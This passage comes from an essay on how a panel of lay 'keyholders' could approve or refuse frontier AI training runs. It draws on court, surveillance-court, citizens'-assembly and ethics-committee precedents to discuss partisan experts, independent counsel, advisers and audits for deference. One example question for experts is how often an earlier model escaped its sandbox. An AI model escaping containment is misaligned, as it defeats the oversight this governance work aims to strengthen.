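Experts may come to believe the case they are there to support. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to think they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was larger on the scale that left more room for judgement. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, lawyers' habit of hiring sympathetic experts can't explain the result.

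Much of a training dossier leaves a lot of room for judgement, so the drift could well be as strong there. Some experts could write down their estimates before learning which side they would assist. The keyholders could then see both the early and later estimates, and the experts would have to explain any large change. However, few people understand frontier training well, and many of them have already taken a public position on it.

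Some slant in a briefing is tolerable when the keyholders expect it. An expert who appears openly as a partisan is less dangerous than one whom the secretariat presents as neutral, and the other side has an incentive to point out the bias.

### Mistakes that both sides share

Opposing briefings can reveal a problem only if at least one side has noticed it. If both sides' experts trained at the same few laboratories and rely on the same tests, they may overlook the same danger, and their agreement will make it look to the keyholders as if there is none.

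If an opposing team corrected every misleading briefing whose flaw it could see, but half of the flaws were ones neither team had thought of, the chance of a misleading briefing would halve. In the earlier example, halving that chance raised the nine keyholders' probability of blocking a dangerous run from 0.80 to about 0.90. More cross-questioning by the same two teams would not raise it further. The joint statement could at least list what neither team had tested, and someone from outside the field, such as a virologist or a bank's fraud investigator, could say what was missing from the list.

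### Experts who testify together

Australian courts have a gentler procedure called concurrent evidence, or informally, hot-tubbing. The opposing experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on what they agree and disagree about. Then they give evidence together. The judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time, and the experts can respond to and question each other directly. The lawyers can still cross-examine them.

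Questioning opposing experts together should reduce some of the partisanship, because an expert is less likely to exaggerate next to a colleague who will notice. It also lets the decision-maker hear two answers to the same question within a minute of each other instead of a day apart. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal studied its own use of the method in 2005 and found that its members were mostly satisfied with it, but that doesn't show that their decisions improved. Gary Edmond, a legal scholar, argued in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) that supporters rely on an idealised picture of how scientists behave and have little evidence that the procedure removes bias.

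A friendly conversation between experts can quickly become too technical for keyholders, who are laypeople without an Australian judge's years of practice at stopping witnesses and making them explain. Two experts who will meet again at conferences may also compromise, or the junior one may defer to the senior. An opposing team whose job is to win has less reason to drop a point.

The two methods can be combined fairly well. Experts could testify together on the facts, such as how often an earlier model escaped its sandbox. The two teams could then argue separately about whether those facts justify starting the run.

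### Who could argue for refusal

In the debate experiments with stories, both debaters had read the whole text. An opposing team that had seen only the developer's ten-page case would be more like someone who hadn't read the story, and could do little more than ask the questions a clever keyholder would ask anyway. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic who knew no more than the judge was no help, which suggests the same thing.

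Several groups know enough to be useful, but each has a problem. A rival developer has the expertise, but it might want the run to fail for commercial reasons, and no company would willingly show it the file. The colleague who writes the dissent report inside OpenAI has read the safety case closely, but depends on OpenAI for a salary. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as Apollo Research's staff are to do at OpenAI, may have seen the previous run firsthand. But if they publicly opposed the next one, the developer would have a reason to keep them out, and others might stop regarding their measurements as neutral. It would be better for them to give the same evidence to both teams.

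A permanent public office could argue for refusal in every case, with the right to see the full dossier, demand further documents and question the developer's engineers. It could hire people who had left the industry and call the dissenting colleague as a witness. Keyholders might stop listening to an office that predictably opposed every run. There is also some evidence that role-played dissent is less effective than genuine dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a genuine dissenter prompted people to think of more original ideas than someone acting the part. The office could therefore choose the experts who were most worried about each run, and tell the keyholders when it had found nobody who was worried.

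Even this office would know only what it had thought to ask for. The scheme could require a senior employee of the developer to sign a statement that the file contains every test result relevant to the run, including unfavourable ones, with heavy penalties if an auditor later finds otherwise. If the developer refuses to hand something over, the office could tell the keyholders, much as Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

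## Advisers and witnesses chosen by the keyholders

An office that argued against every run would work for one side, just as the developer's team does, so the keyholders would still have nobody of their own to tell them that an answer was evasive or that both teams had ignored something. Four powers could help: appointing independent counsel (an adviser who owes a duty only to them), hiring technical advisers, calling for witnesses and documents, and choosing or dismissing the secretariat. Each takes some control over information away from the people who brief the panel. But laypeople may not know whom to hire or what to ask for, so they might not use these powers, or might simply defer to the people they choose.

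### A lawyer for the panel

Counsel would tell the keyholders what they are allowed to do. If the ballot offers only approval and refusal, counsel can say whether the keyholders may add "postpone". Counsel can also check whether a condition the secretariat has drafted would bind the developer. Without counsel, the keyholders would have to ask the people who wrote the ballot and the condition.

Magistrates in England and Wales already have help of this kind. They are unpaid volunteers who need no legal qualifications and try less serious crimes, usually in twos or threes. A legal adviser sits with them to explain the law, the procedure and the sentencing guidelines. The adviser may remind them what a witness said but must not help decide whether it was true. Magistrates don't choose their advisers, who work for the courts service, but the law stops ministers from telling an adviser what to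 say in a case.

Magistrates often want advice after they have withdrawn to a private room. The Criminal Procedure Rules require an adviser who joins them there to tell the parties about any advice. The accompanying practice directions treat such advice as provisional. The adviser repeats it in open court, lets the parties dispute it, and then confirms or changes it.

Keyholders' counsel could similarly send both teams a note of any advice that might affect the vote. The developer could correct a misreading of its file, and the opposing team could object if counsel had gone beyond explaining the law and hinted at how to vote. The keyholders' own questions should stay private, because people may not ask basic questions in front of a developer's engineers. The analogy is close for legal advice, where a higher court can correct mistakes. It is weaker for technical advice, because no court can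 settle whether a forecast about a new model is sound.

The English courts are also strict about conflicts of interest. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), the High Court overturned a motorcyclist's conviction for dangerous driving because the clerk who joined the magistrates while they deliberated belonged to a law firm that was seeking damages from the motorcyclist. The magistrates said they had not consulted the clerk, but the court held that justice had to be seen to be done. By that standard, a lawyer whose firm advised any AI developer could not advise the keyholders, which would rule out many of the lawyers who know the subject.

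Counsel could also make the panel timid. A cautious lawyer might warn that refusing to sign would lead to a lawsuit, and keyholders might sign to avoid one. The scheme could prevent this fairly easily by protecting keyholders from personal liability for honest decisions.

### When the evidence is secret

The US surveillance court, which approves most applications after hearing only the government, can seek independent advice but seldom does. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required it to designate at least five outsiders eligible to serve as amici curiae, or friends of the court. A judge must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds this inappropriate, and may appoint one in any other case. The amicus can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain how a technology works.

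Between 2016 and 2018, judges received well over a thousand applications a year but made roughly ten amicus appointments a year or fewer. None of the four judges in the Carter Page case appointed an amicus. The case raised no obvious new question of law, and the judges didn't know that the FBI had left anything out.

In 2020, the Senate voted 77 to 19 to make amici the norm in politically sensitive cases and give them more access to evidence, but the bill never became law. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 requires an amicus, with some exceptions, in the yearly review of a large programme that targets foreigners abroad, but it confines amici to the issues that the court identifies. That limit would work badly for keyholders, who would most need an adviser on the issues they had overlooked. Their counsel should see every dossier and be free to raise anything in it.

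Even a careful choice of adviser can look wrong. In January 2020, the surveillance court's presiding judge appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the reforms that the FBI had promised after the Page case. Republicans reasonably objected that Kris had publicly defended the Page surveillance. Kris then gave the court reasonable advice, telling it that the FBI's reforms were insufficient. This suggests that an adviser's past opinions are only a rough guide to what he will do in the job.

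Britain uses security-cleared barristers called special advocates when the government relies on evidence it won't show the other party, for example in an appeal against deportation. The Attorney General appoints them, though the person concerned can usually express a preference. Under the 1997 law that introduced the role, the special advocate represents that person's interests but is not responsible to them. Once the advocate has seen the secret material, the two generally can't discuss it, so the advocate can't ask, for example, where the person was on a date mentioned in the file.

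The advocate can ask the court for permission to communicate, but the government is told of the request and can object. Special advocates have complained that they cannot answer secret evidence properly without instructions and have little practical chance of calling their own experts. In 2009, the House of Lords held in *AF (No 3)* that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

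In that system, the judge sees all the evidence. Keyholders would be deciding, as the judge does, so their counsel could explain secret passages to them if both had clearance. But counsel who found a worrying passage about viruses could not consult a virologist who lacked clearance, so the scheme would need a pool of specialists who already had it. If an intelligence service did the vetting, it could keep an awkward adviser out of the pool.

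A developer might propose that counsel, rather than the keyholders, read the most sensitive pages and report back. If counsel then said that nothing in those pages was troubling, they would be asking the keyholders to defer without seeing the evidence. Two advisers could read the pages separately and write down their conclusions before conferring, which would at least reveal any disagreement. Giving the keyholders a summary that both advisers had checked would be better, and letting them read the pages themselves would be best.

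### Technical advisers on the payroll

An adviser who knows how developers train models can read the 580 pages of a 600-page file that the keyholders don't read. She can tell them if a test used an easier version of the task, or ask an evaluator to repeat the test. Unlike a witness, who appears once, she stays and can compare today's assurances with last year's.

The Dutch Citizens' Assembly on Climate, whose 175 members met from January to September 2025, is a partial example. The research institute CE Delft assessed how all 23 of the assembly's recommendations would affect emissions, the economy and society (*Impact Assessment of the National Citizens’ Assembly on Climate Advice*). The analysis, by Bergsma, Odenhoven and Schep (2025) in *Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat*, names the assembly as its client and estimates that the plans would cut Dutch emissions by 5 to 17 million tonnes a year,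 a wide range but still useful to politicians.

The report appeared in December, nearly three months after the members' last working meeting. Advice that arrives after a vote can still help a government respond, but keyholders would need it before they voted. They would also be checking someone else's claims rather than proposals of their own. An institute can estimate the effects of a train ticket without confidential information, but the keyholders' advisers could do little unless the developer had to answer their questions.

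Hiring advisers is probably the most expensive of the four powers, because people who can judge a frontier training run can earn a great deal at the companies that do the training. It also carries the greatest risk that keyholders will replace one kind of deference with another. After a year of good advice, nine keyholders might sign whatever their chief technical adviser recommended. Advisers could reduce this risk by each giving their own estimates and reasons without recommending whether to sign.

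### Choosing whom to hear and what to see

Organisers normally choose an assembly's witnesses. DemocracyNext's *Conditions for success* recommends that the commissioning authority and the operator set up a content group to prepare an information kit and a list of speakers. Members of the Dutch assembly had much more say. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Your voice has been heard*, they decided "as far as possible" what information they wanted and which experts and interest groups to talk to, while an independent advisory board checked the balance. Graham Smith, a British scholar of citizens' assemblies, told the members that no earlier assembly had had so much control over its own process.

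Researchers from three Dutch institutions evaluated the assembly for the interior ministry, whose *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad* summarises their first findings. Members had a relatively large say over information and experts, which helped bring in different kinds of knowledge. Almost all members felt that crucial parts of the process were theirs. But organising reliable and diverse knowledge on such a polarised subject was difficult. The question turned out to be too broad, the time for organising the assembly seems to have been too short, and members repeatedly reported working many more hours than planned.

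The ministry had helped set up the assembly and had reason to like what it read, but its summary reports failings as well as successes. Members could feel a sense of ownership while choosing from a list somebody else had written, so that feeling doesn't show that they judged the evidence independently. Wynia's Week's *Het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* alleges that civil servants drew up a list of approved experts and reluctantly added a few dissenters. This is weak evidence, because the column also accuses the assembly of leading to "climate totalitarianism". The official plan let members raise further questions and invite other perspectives. But people with little time tend to start with the names in front of them, so keyholders should know who wrote any list they receive.

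The members used their freedom to go beyond the original question. Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat's *Advies*, which they wrote themselves, notes that they could add questions of their own and answer them. They met behind closed doors, which they considered crucial for speaking freely without direct influence from outside interests. Over nine in ten supported taxing carbon dioxide and nitrogen emissions from farming, a step the government had not dared to take and later declined. The assembly evidently wasn't following the government, though members could still have relied heavily on experts who favoured the tax.

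Keyholders would face a harder subject than the Dutch assembly did. In *Vragen van het lid Eerdmans (JA21)* (Eerdmans and Hermans, 2025), a parliamentary question with a minister's answer, the cabinet says that a suitable question for a citizens' assembly should be manageable, not too technical and close to people's personal lives. A 600-page dossier on a training run would meet none of these criteria. EP Groningen adds that the assembly deliberately focused on what members thought was fair and didn't expect them to be technical experts. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that citizens can take charge of their information, but it only weakly supports the idea that they would know what to ask for about an AI model.

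Keyholders also need more than the power to invite people. The Dutch members could hear from willing speakers, but the most useful witness about a training run might be an engineer whose employer would prefer that she not testify. A legal power to summon her would help, as would a rule that pauses the developer's application until it makes her available, because the delay would then hurt the developer.

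Three keyholders should be enough to call a witness or request a document, even though signing takes five. Otherwise the five who were ready to sign could prevent the other four from looking for a reason not to. Germany's constitution similarly lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members force it to set up a committee of inquiry with the power to gather evidence. A small group of keyholders could use such requests to delay a run they had already decided to oppose, so the scheme might limit each dossier to, say, six requests.

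The developer could also send too much. A keyholder who asked for "everything on cyberattacks" might receive 10,000 pages the day before the vote. A technical adviser could help her ask for something narrower, such as all the tests that staff began but did not finish. Keyholders may invite witnesses who are famous or who already agree with them. An adviser could suggest the best-informed critic of each witness, but the keyholders would have to be willing to listen.

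Letting citizens choose the experts might also make the public trust the result more. In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik designed a survey experiment about the Dutch assembly to test this. They told a random half of respondents that the assembly's members had chosen what information to receive and which experts to invite, and told the rest only that experts had informed the members. The abstract gives no result, but a related experiment in Finland suggests the effect is small at most.

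In *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025), 2,992 Finns read about a citizens' jury on climate policy. Their general trust in the jury did not depend on whether they learned who had organised it, how it had chosen its members or that it had heard experts. It rose when they read the jury's recommendations and reasons. Himmelroos and colleagues also cite research by Már and Gastil in which people found a panel less legitimate after learning that it had heard advocates for and against a proposal. Keyholders might therefore gain more public trust by publishing their reasons than by explaining how they chose their witnesses, though good witnesses would still matter for getting the decision right.

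### Appointing and dismissing the secretariat

Choosing their own officials would give the keyholders influence over the ballot, the summary and the timetable. Officials who owed their jobs to the keyholders, rather than to a prime minister as in Ireland, would have less reason to please a government or a developer.

The nearest example of citizens permanently in charge of such work is the Citizens' Council in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium. The regional parliament created it in 2019, as Christoph Niessen and Min Reuchamps describe in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2022). Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have served on earlier citizens' assemblies. They serve for 18 months, and a third of them change every six months. The council chooses the subjects for new assemblies, sets their size and length, and tracks what politicians do with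 their recommendations. A permanent secretary handles the daily work, including the lottery and the meetings.

The council sets the agenda, but its secretary works in the parliament's administration, and the parliament provides the money. This arrangement seems to suit a region of fewer than 80,000 people whose parliament wanted the scheme. Keyholders might need more independence from a state that wanted a training run to go ahead.

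A council of former keyholders could appoint the head of the secretariat for the next panel. Its members would know which summaries had misled them, and they would no longer be making decisions that developers were waiting for. But they might be too fond of their old staff, so new keyholders should keep the right to dismiss the head.

Dismissing an official in the middle of a dossier could look like revenge for unwelcome news, and officials who feared dismissal might tell the keyholders what they wanted to hear. The panel could therefore vote on dismissals only between dossiers, require six of its nine votes, and publish its reasons. Replacing one person is also much less disruptive than replacing everybody, because the other staff would remember how the panel had handled earlier runs.

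### An expert to choose the experts

Keyholders who can't tell a good technical adviser from a bad one could ask an expert to choose for them, but then they have to choose that expert. They could seek advice on that choice too, and so on, though the chain always starts with a layperson's judgement. It can still improve on that judgement, depending on the kinds of mistakes the bad choosers in the chain make.

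In an invented example, half the candidates are good and half are bad. After interviews, keyholders pick a good one 55% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. They then let this person choose their technical adviser. Let *p* be the probability that the chooser is good, *a* the probability that a good chooser picks a good adviser, and *b* the probability that a bad chooser does. The probability of ending up with a good adviser is

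*p′* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose good choosers make a good choice 90% of the time, and bad ones pick at random and make a good choice half the time. If a keyholder has a 0.55 chance of being a good chooser, the adviser they choose has a 0.72 chance of being good. If the keyholder instead picks someone else to choose the adviser, that chance rises to 0.79, and with longer chains it approaches 0.83.

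But bad choosers may prefer their friends. If they pick a good adviser only 10% of the time, the probability of ending up with a good adviser falls slightly, from 0.55 to 0.54, and longer chains of delegation lower it towards 0.50. Delegating the choice therefore helps if the keyholders risk choosing somebody incompetent, but not if they risk choosing a member of a clique. Cliques are a realistic danger in a field as small as frontier AI.

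The keyholders can check some things about a candidate without relying on someone else's judgment. They can find out who has paid the candidate and, as Goldman suggests, compare the candidate's old forecasts with what happened. They could also give every candidate the dossier for a completed run and ask for two pages on its weaknesses. Once everybody knows what went wrong in that run, a layperson can see which candidates spotted it. The candidates couldn't know which run it was, which may be hard to arrange for a famous model.

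### Who makes the appointments

Keyholders don't have to make the whole choice themselves. A lottery, the rival organisations or a court could do part of it.

| Who chooses | Main advantage | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The keyholders, after interviews | The adviser knows whom to serve | They pick the most likeable or agreeable candidate |
| A lottery from a roster | Nobody can arrange for a friendly adviser | Whoever wrote the roster has already made most of the choice |
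| Rival organisations, each striking out names | Each can remove people it has reason to distrust | Only people who have never said anything controversial remain |
| A court | Judges have practice in finding conflicts of interest | Judges may know no more about AI than the keyholders do |

Combining methods would avoid some of these problems. Any qualified person could join a roster of 20. Developers as a group could strike out four names and their critics another four, and a court would check the remaining 12 or more for conflicts of interest. A lottery would then draw six for the keyholders to interview. No single party could install an ally, and the keyholders would still make the final appointment. The weak point is the definition of "qualified". If it required five years at a frontier laboratory, the roster would exclude most people who had never worked for a developer.

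A well-chosen adviser can lose independence later. The scheme could fix the budget for several years, so that nobody could cut it after an unpopular refusal. A single long term would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, serves a single 15-year term. That would be too long for a field that changes as fast as AI, but four years might work.

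Limits on later employment matter as much. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking paid work from a bank they were responsible for examining. A similar rule for the keyholders' advisers would stop a developer from immediately rewarding a lenient adviser with a job. It would also put off good candidates, unless the scheme paid them during the wait. Even then, an adviser might hope for a job once the year was over.

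Counsel's duty of loyalty is hard to apply when the nine keyholders disagree. If counsel took instructions from the majority, five keyholders could tell counsel to stop investigating something that worried the other four. Counsel should owe the duty to the panel as a body, answer questions from any member, and give all nine the same written answer.

### Rough staffing for nine keyholders

To handle about ten dossiers a year, the panel might employ two lawyers, four technical advisers and one person to track requests for documents. The technical advisers would cover capability tests, training methods, computer security and biological risks. They would be separate from the secretariat, so each group could notice the other's mistakes.

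Seven people would cost a little over $3 million a year, at an average of $450,000 each including secure offices. Outside tests and specialists might cost another $2 million, and paying former advisers during their year of restrictions about $1 million. The total, roughly $6 million, is similar to the €6.18 million budget of the Dutch assembly, whose chair had asked for 10% to 15% more. It would add 0.06% to the developers' costs if they did ten runs at a billion dollars each. The pay might still be too low to attract the best people, some of whom could earn several times as much at a laboratory.

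The advisers would be limited more by time than by money. An adviser who reads 20 pages of technical material an hour needs 30 hours, or nearly four working days, to read a 600-page dossier before she starts checking its claims. The advisers should therefore receive the dossier at least two weeks before the keyholders do. In that time they could demand missing documents and commission a test, and counsel could tell the keyholders on the first morning what the developer had refused to provide.

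At least two of the technical advisers should read the whole file separately. If one adviser corrected half of the misleading briefings in the earlier example, the nine keyholders would have about a 0.90 probability of blocking the dangerous run. A second, equally good adviser whose mistakes were independent of the first's would raise that to about 0.94.

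## How to test whether keyholders are only following advice

Keyholders with competent staff and well-chosen advisers should usually agree with them, so a long run of agreement is weak evidence of deference. Suppose an attentive panel, one that checks the evidence and is ready to refuse, would reach the same decision as the secretariat on 95% of dossiers. The probability that it agrees 20 times out of 20 is

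0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

A panel that always defers will agree with its advisers all 20 times, while an attentive panel has about a 36% chance of doing so. Twenty agreements are therefore only about 2.8 times as likely from a deferring panel as from an attentive one. Someone who started at even odds should end up about 74% confident that the panel defers.

If an attentive panel would agree with staff on 95% of dossiers, it would take 59 agreements in a row to favour deference by 20 to one. At ten dossiers a year that would take almost six years, long after keyholders with two-year terms had left. Agreement is stronger evidence of deference when the staff's advice is worse, because an attentive panel would reject it more often. If such a panel would agree on only 80% of dossiers, 20 agreements in a row would favour deference by 87 to one. But outsiders don't know which figure is right, just as they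 can't tell from a high approval rate whether the applications were good.

A single disagreement rules out complete deference, but a panel could still overrule its staff on an occasional minor run and follow them on every important one. Better tests vary the advice, or record what the keyholders thought and did before they agreed with it.

### Private votes before and after the recommendation

The simplest test is to have the keyholders vote in private three times: after they have studied the evidence, after they hear what the staff recommend, and after they hear the staff's reasons. If four would sign at the first vote and eight at the second, the recommendation alone has changed four people's votes. Some of them may have checked the staff's record and found it reliable, which is not deference, so keyholders should state on the ballot why they changed their vote. Changes at the third vote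 are more likely to come from ordinary persuasion.

Roberts and Escobar tracked 47 jurors in much this way in *Involving communities in deliberation* (2015), a study of three Scottish citizens' juries. The juries, in Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy, drew up principles for onshore wind farms. Jurors filled in questionnaires at the start and end of both days, using private codes that let the researchers link each person's answers without identifying them. Opinions changed most on the day the witnesses spoke. In Coldstream and Aberfeldy, some jurors became more favourable and others less, so the average hardly moved. An auditor who saw only the totals for nine keyholders could miss two people who had switched in opposite directions.

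Three ballots would take perhaps half an hour per dossier, and a quarter of the Scottish jurors would have liked to spend less time on questionnaires. The main weakness is that the staff's view may already have influenced their summary. The first ballot would then reflect that view, and the later ones would show no change. Voting early may also make people reluctant to change their minds. And a keyholder can think hard without changing their vote. One Aberfeldy juror ended with the same opinion she started with, but felt she could now back it up.

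The Deliberative Reason Index tries to measure reasoning as well as opinion. Members rate how far they agree with a list of considerations and rank the available options. Researchers then compare, for each pair of members, how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are. The index is high when the two similarities match, so that members who agree on the considerations also rank the options alike. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority.

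The deliberative reason index would catch only some deference. If several keyholders signed even though their own answers favoured refusal, the index would fall, and somebody should ask them why. But if all nine adopted the secretariat's reasons as well as its conclusion, they would score very well. *Deliberative reason index*, a chapter on the method, describes the index as measuring a property of the group, so it can't identify which member deferred. Nine people also make only 36 pairs to compare, and a choice between approving and refusing gives them little to rank.

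*How Deliberation Happens* found that reasoning improved most where organisers had first built up the group and its norms of discussion. Without this groundwork, it reports, expecting to affect policy directly may impede reasoning when the subject is complex. Keyholders would have a binding vote on a very complex subject, so they should probably spend some days working together before their first dossier arrives. A follow-up article, *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), objects that the study concentrated on how deliberation improved and overlooked what might make it worse.

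### One dossier, two panels

Another test is to give a second panel a separately prepared briefing on the same run and compare the two panels' decisions. Different decisions may not be due to the briefings, because the panels themselves also differ.

The Helensburgh and Aberfeldy juries heard the same five witnesses, but Helensburgh turned against onshore wind power, while Aberfeldy reached principles much like those of Coldstream, where two of the witnesses were different. The Helensburgh jurors had been less favourable to wind farms from the start, and few of them challenged the emerging consensus. Someone who compared only Helensburgh with Coldstream might have attributed their different conclusions to the change of witnesses, when the difference probably came from the jurors.

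Research ethics committees offer a closer comparison, because they approve or reject applications and include lay members. England's Health Research Authority sometimes sends one application to many of its committees to see whether they agree. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes of two such exercises. It also analysed a trial of blood transfusion in premature babies, for which the researchers had applied to 12 committees without revealing that they were comparing the answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the committees' opinions.

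| Application | Did the committees know it was an exercise? | Opinions | Chance that two committees picked at random differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine for urinary infections | Yes | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | Yes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |
| Blood transfusion in premature babies | No | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |

Committees with identical files often disagreed, although in the two announced exercises their opinions may have been less consistent because they couldn't question the researchers, which they can normally do. Given this disagreement, if two keyholder panels with different briefings reached different decisions on one run, we would learn almost nothing about the effect of the briefings.

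A better experiment would change only the recommendation and wouldn't require lying to the panels. Several panels would study the same old dossier, half of them with the staff's recommendation and half without it. Since they would all have the same evidence, any consistent difference between the two groups' votes would come from knowing what the staff thought.

If 30% of panels would approve without the recommendation and 70% with it, researchers would need about 24 panels with the recommendation and 24 without it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Each Scottish jury cost about £11,000, even with researchers and witnesses giving their time free, so 48 panels at that price would cost about £528,000. A scheme could afford this once, using a dossier that was no longer secret. Testing 48 individuals who read the dossier alone would be much cheaper, but it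 would leave out discussion, which might correct or spread deference.

An auditor may also be able to compare a panel's decisions with its own earlier ones. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened online juries on similar cases and changed the members' pseudonyms so that they didn't realise they had worked together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. An auditor could likewise bring back a disguised version of an early dossier with the opposite recommendation. However, keyholders who sit in one room for two years would recognise each other, and might well remember the dossier too.

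### Reasons and questions

After voting, and before anyone announces the result, each keyholder could spend ten minutes writing the strongest reason against their own vote. They could then add what fact would have changed their vote and where they looked for it. The second answer would be more direct evidence about deference. An outside reader who didn't know how each person had voted would compare the answers with the file.

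This costs almost nothing, but a keyholder could copy a good objection from the opposing team's ten pages without considering it. Keyholders who write well would also seem more independent than they are. An answer is more convincing evidence of independent judgment if it mentions something from the full dossier that was not in the summary.

Keyholders' questions are harder to fake than what they write afterwards. Someone outside the secretariat could log every question, who asked it, what the developer replied and whether the dossier changed. If the keyholders asked why a safety test had stopped early and the developer then repeated the test, the keyholders had clearly done some checking.

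The number of questions keyholders ask is much weaker evidence. In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees' comments covered 130 themes. Only eight of these came up in more than half the committees, and many of the rest concerned details of the paperwork. A good question may also get a satisfactory answer and change nothing. Developers who knew about the log might even leave an easy gap for the keyholders to find.

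An undercover investigation in the United States shows how much a few questions can matter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, invented a medical device company and sent three commercial review boards a deliberately vague plan for testing a surgical device on women. Such boards must approve medical research on people, and each should have at least one member from outside science. According to Kutz's testimony to Congress, *Human Subjects Research* (2009), one board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and another asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators had no good answers and stopped seeking approval from either board.

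The third board asked for minor edits, judged the plan "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. The applicants had told it that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device. The board didn't search the agency's online database, which would have shown no such clearance.

### Dossiers with known flaws

GAO could be sure that the third board was wrong because GAO had written the application itself. An auditor could test keyholders the same way by occasionally sending them a dossier with a known flaw, after disabling the keys so that their signatures could not start anything.

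Airports routinely test security officers this way. X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real luggage, then tell officers whether they caught the fake. Under EU rules, officers who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the images. The scores seem to measure real skill, since they predicted how well officers did when people tried to smuggle actual prohibited items past them. The images also keep officers alert, because people who hardly ever see a threat become worse at spotting one. Keyholders who had read 15 sound dossiers in a row could well have the same problem.

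To test for deference, the auditor should put a false claim in the advice that the keyholders could catch by reading the dossier. For example, the summary might recommend approval and list every safety test as finished, while page 412 of the dossier shows that the developer abandoned one. A panel that only followed advice would approve the run. The auditor also needs to send some test dossiers without flaws, because otherwise a panel that refused everything would get a perfect score.

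Suppose the keyholders catch the flaw in three of ten such dossiers. A panel that always deferred would catch none, so they can't be deferring completely. But the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If they caught the flaw in 30 of 100 dossiers, the interval would still run from 21% to 40%.

An airport officer's score becomes reasonably reliable after about 100 test images. Officers see enough bags to reach that number, but keyholders given two test dossiers a year would need 50 years. Counting each keyholder's private vote helps a little, but nine votes on one dossier provide much less evidence than nine separate tests because the keyholders share a briefing.

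Ten test dossiers are still much better than 20 real ones for detecting complete deference. If an attentive panel would catch 30% of the flaws, it would have about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of missing all ten, so ten misses would favour complete deference over that level of attentiveness by about 35 to one.

Keyholders who miss a planted flaw may have deferred to their briefers, or the flaw may have been hard to find, since careful readers miss things too. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal put nine major errors into papers and sent them to its reviewers, who found 2.6 on average. *The Peer Review Process* describes a similar test from 1998 in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. An auditor should therefore give the same dossiers to specialists first, to learn how hard the flaws are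 to find, and then check whether any keyholder opened the page containing the flaw. If nobody opened it, deference is much more likely, but a keyholder who read the page and misunderstood it needs a better technical adviser.

Inventing a convincing 600-page dossier would cost $75,000 if two technical specialists, each paid $450,000 a year, spent a month on it, and the panel would lose several days of work. People may recognise the fake anyway. Airport officers judged that 34% of the test images contained a visible flaw in the projection or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An application from an unknown company would look about as odd, because there are few frontier developers.

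A cheaper test would copy the airports more exactly by planting one false statement in the summary of a real dossier. The keyholders would cast a provisional vote at the end of the first day, and the auditor would then reveal the error and correct it in writing. The keys would stay disabled until everyone had confirmed reading the correction. This could happen several times a year, but some keyholders might still half-remember the false statement, and a developer could fairly complain that an auditor had misdescribed its run.

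### Consent, and the power of whoever writes the tests

Secret tests deceive people who have agreed to perform a public duty, but announcing each test may change how they behave. Among the ethics committees that knew they were taking part in an exercise, some seemed to overdo their comments and others made surprisingly few. A reasonable compromise is to tell keyholders before they accept the job that they will face a certain number of unannounced tests a year, so that anyone who objects can decline, and to reveal each test as soon as they have voted.

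Tests can do harm even when keyholders have consented to them in advance. A keyholder who suspects that an alarming dossier is only a test may take it less seriously, which would be disastrous if it were real. The scheme could reduce this risk by keeping tests rare and treating every vote as real until the auditor says otherwise. The secretariat's staff should not have to lie, and keyholders might stop trusting them on real runs if they wrote the false summary. The auditor should therefore alter the text after the staff have finished and take responsibility for it.

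Whoever designs the tests also gains influence over real decisions. If every planted flaw concerned cyberattacks, the keyholders would learn to read the cyber chapter closely and skim the one on biological weapons. An auditor who embarrassed them for missing flaws but never for refusing wrongly would push them towards refusing, and one who did the opposite would push them towards signing. To limit this influence, planted flaws should be matters of fact, such as a missing test or a figure that contradicts an annex, and auditors should not mark a keyholder wrong for accepting or rejecting a 2% risk.

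Harsh consequences would add to this influence. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that the board that approved GAO's fake study announced the following month that it would close. That may have been deserved, given how little the board had checked. But if one failure could close a keyholder panel, anyone who wanted to get rid of the panel would only need to write a hard enough test. Even a good panel that catches 70% of flaws would fail some tests.

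### Who should run the tests and publish the results

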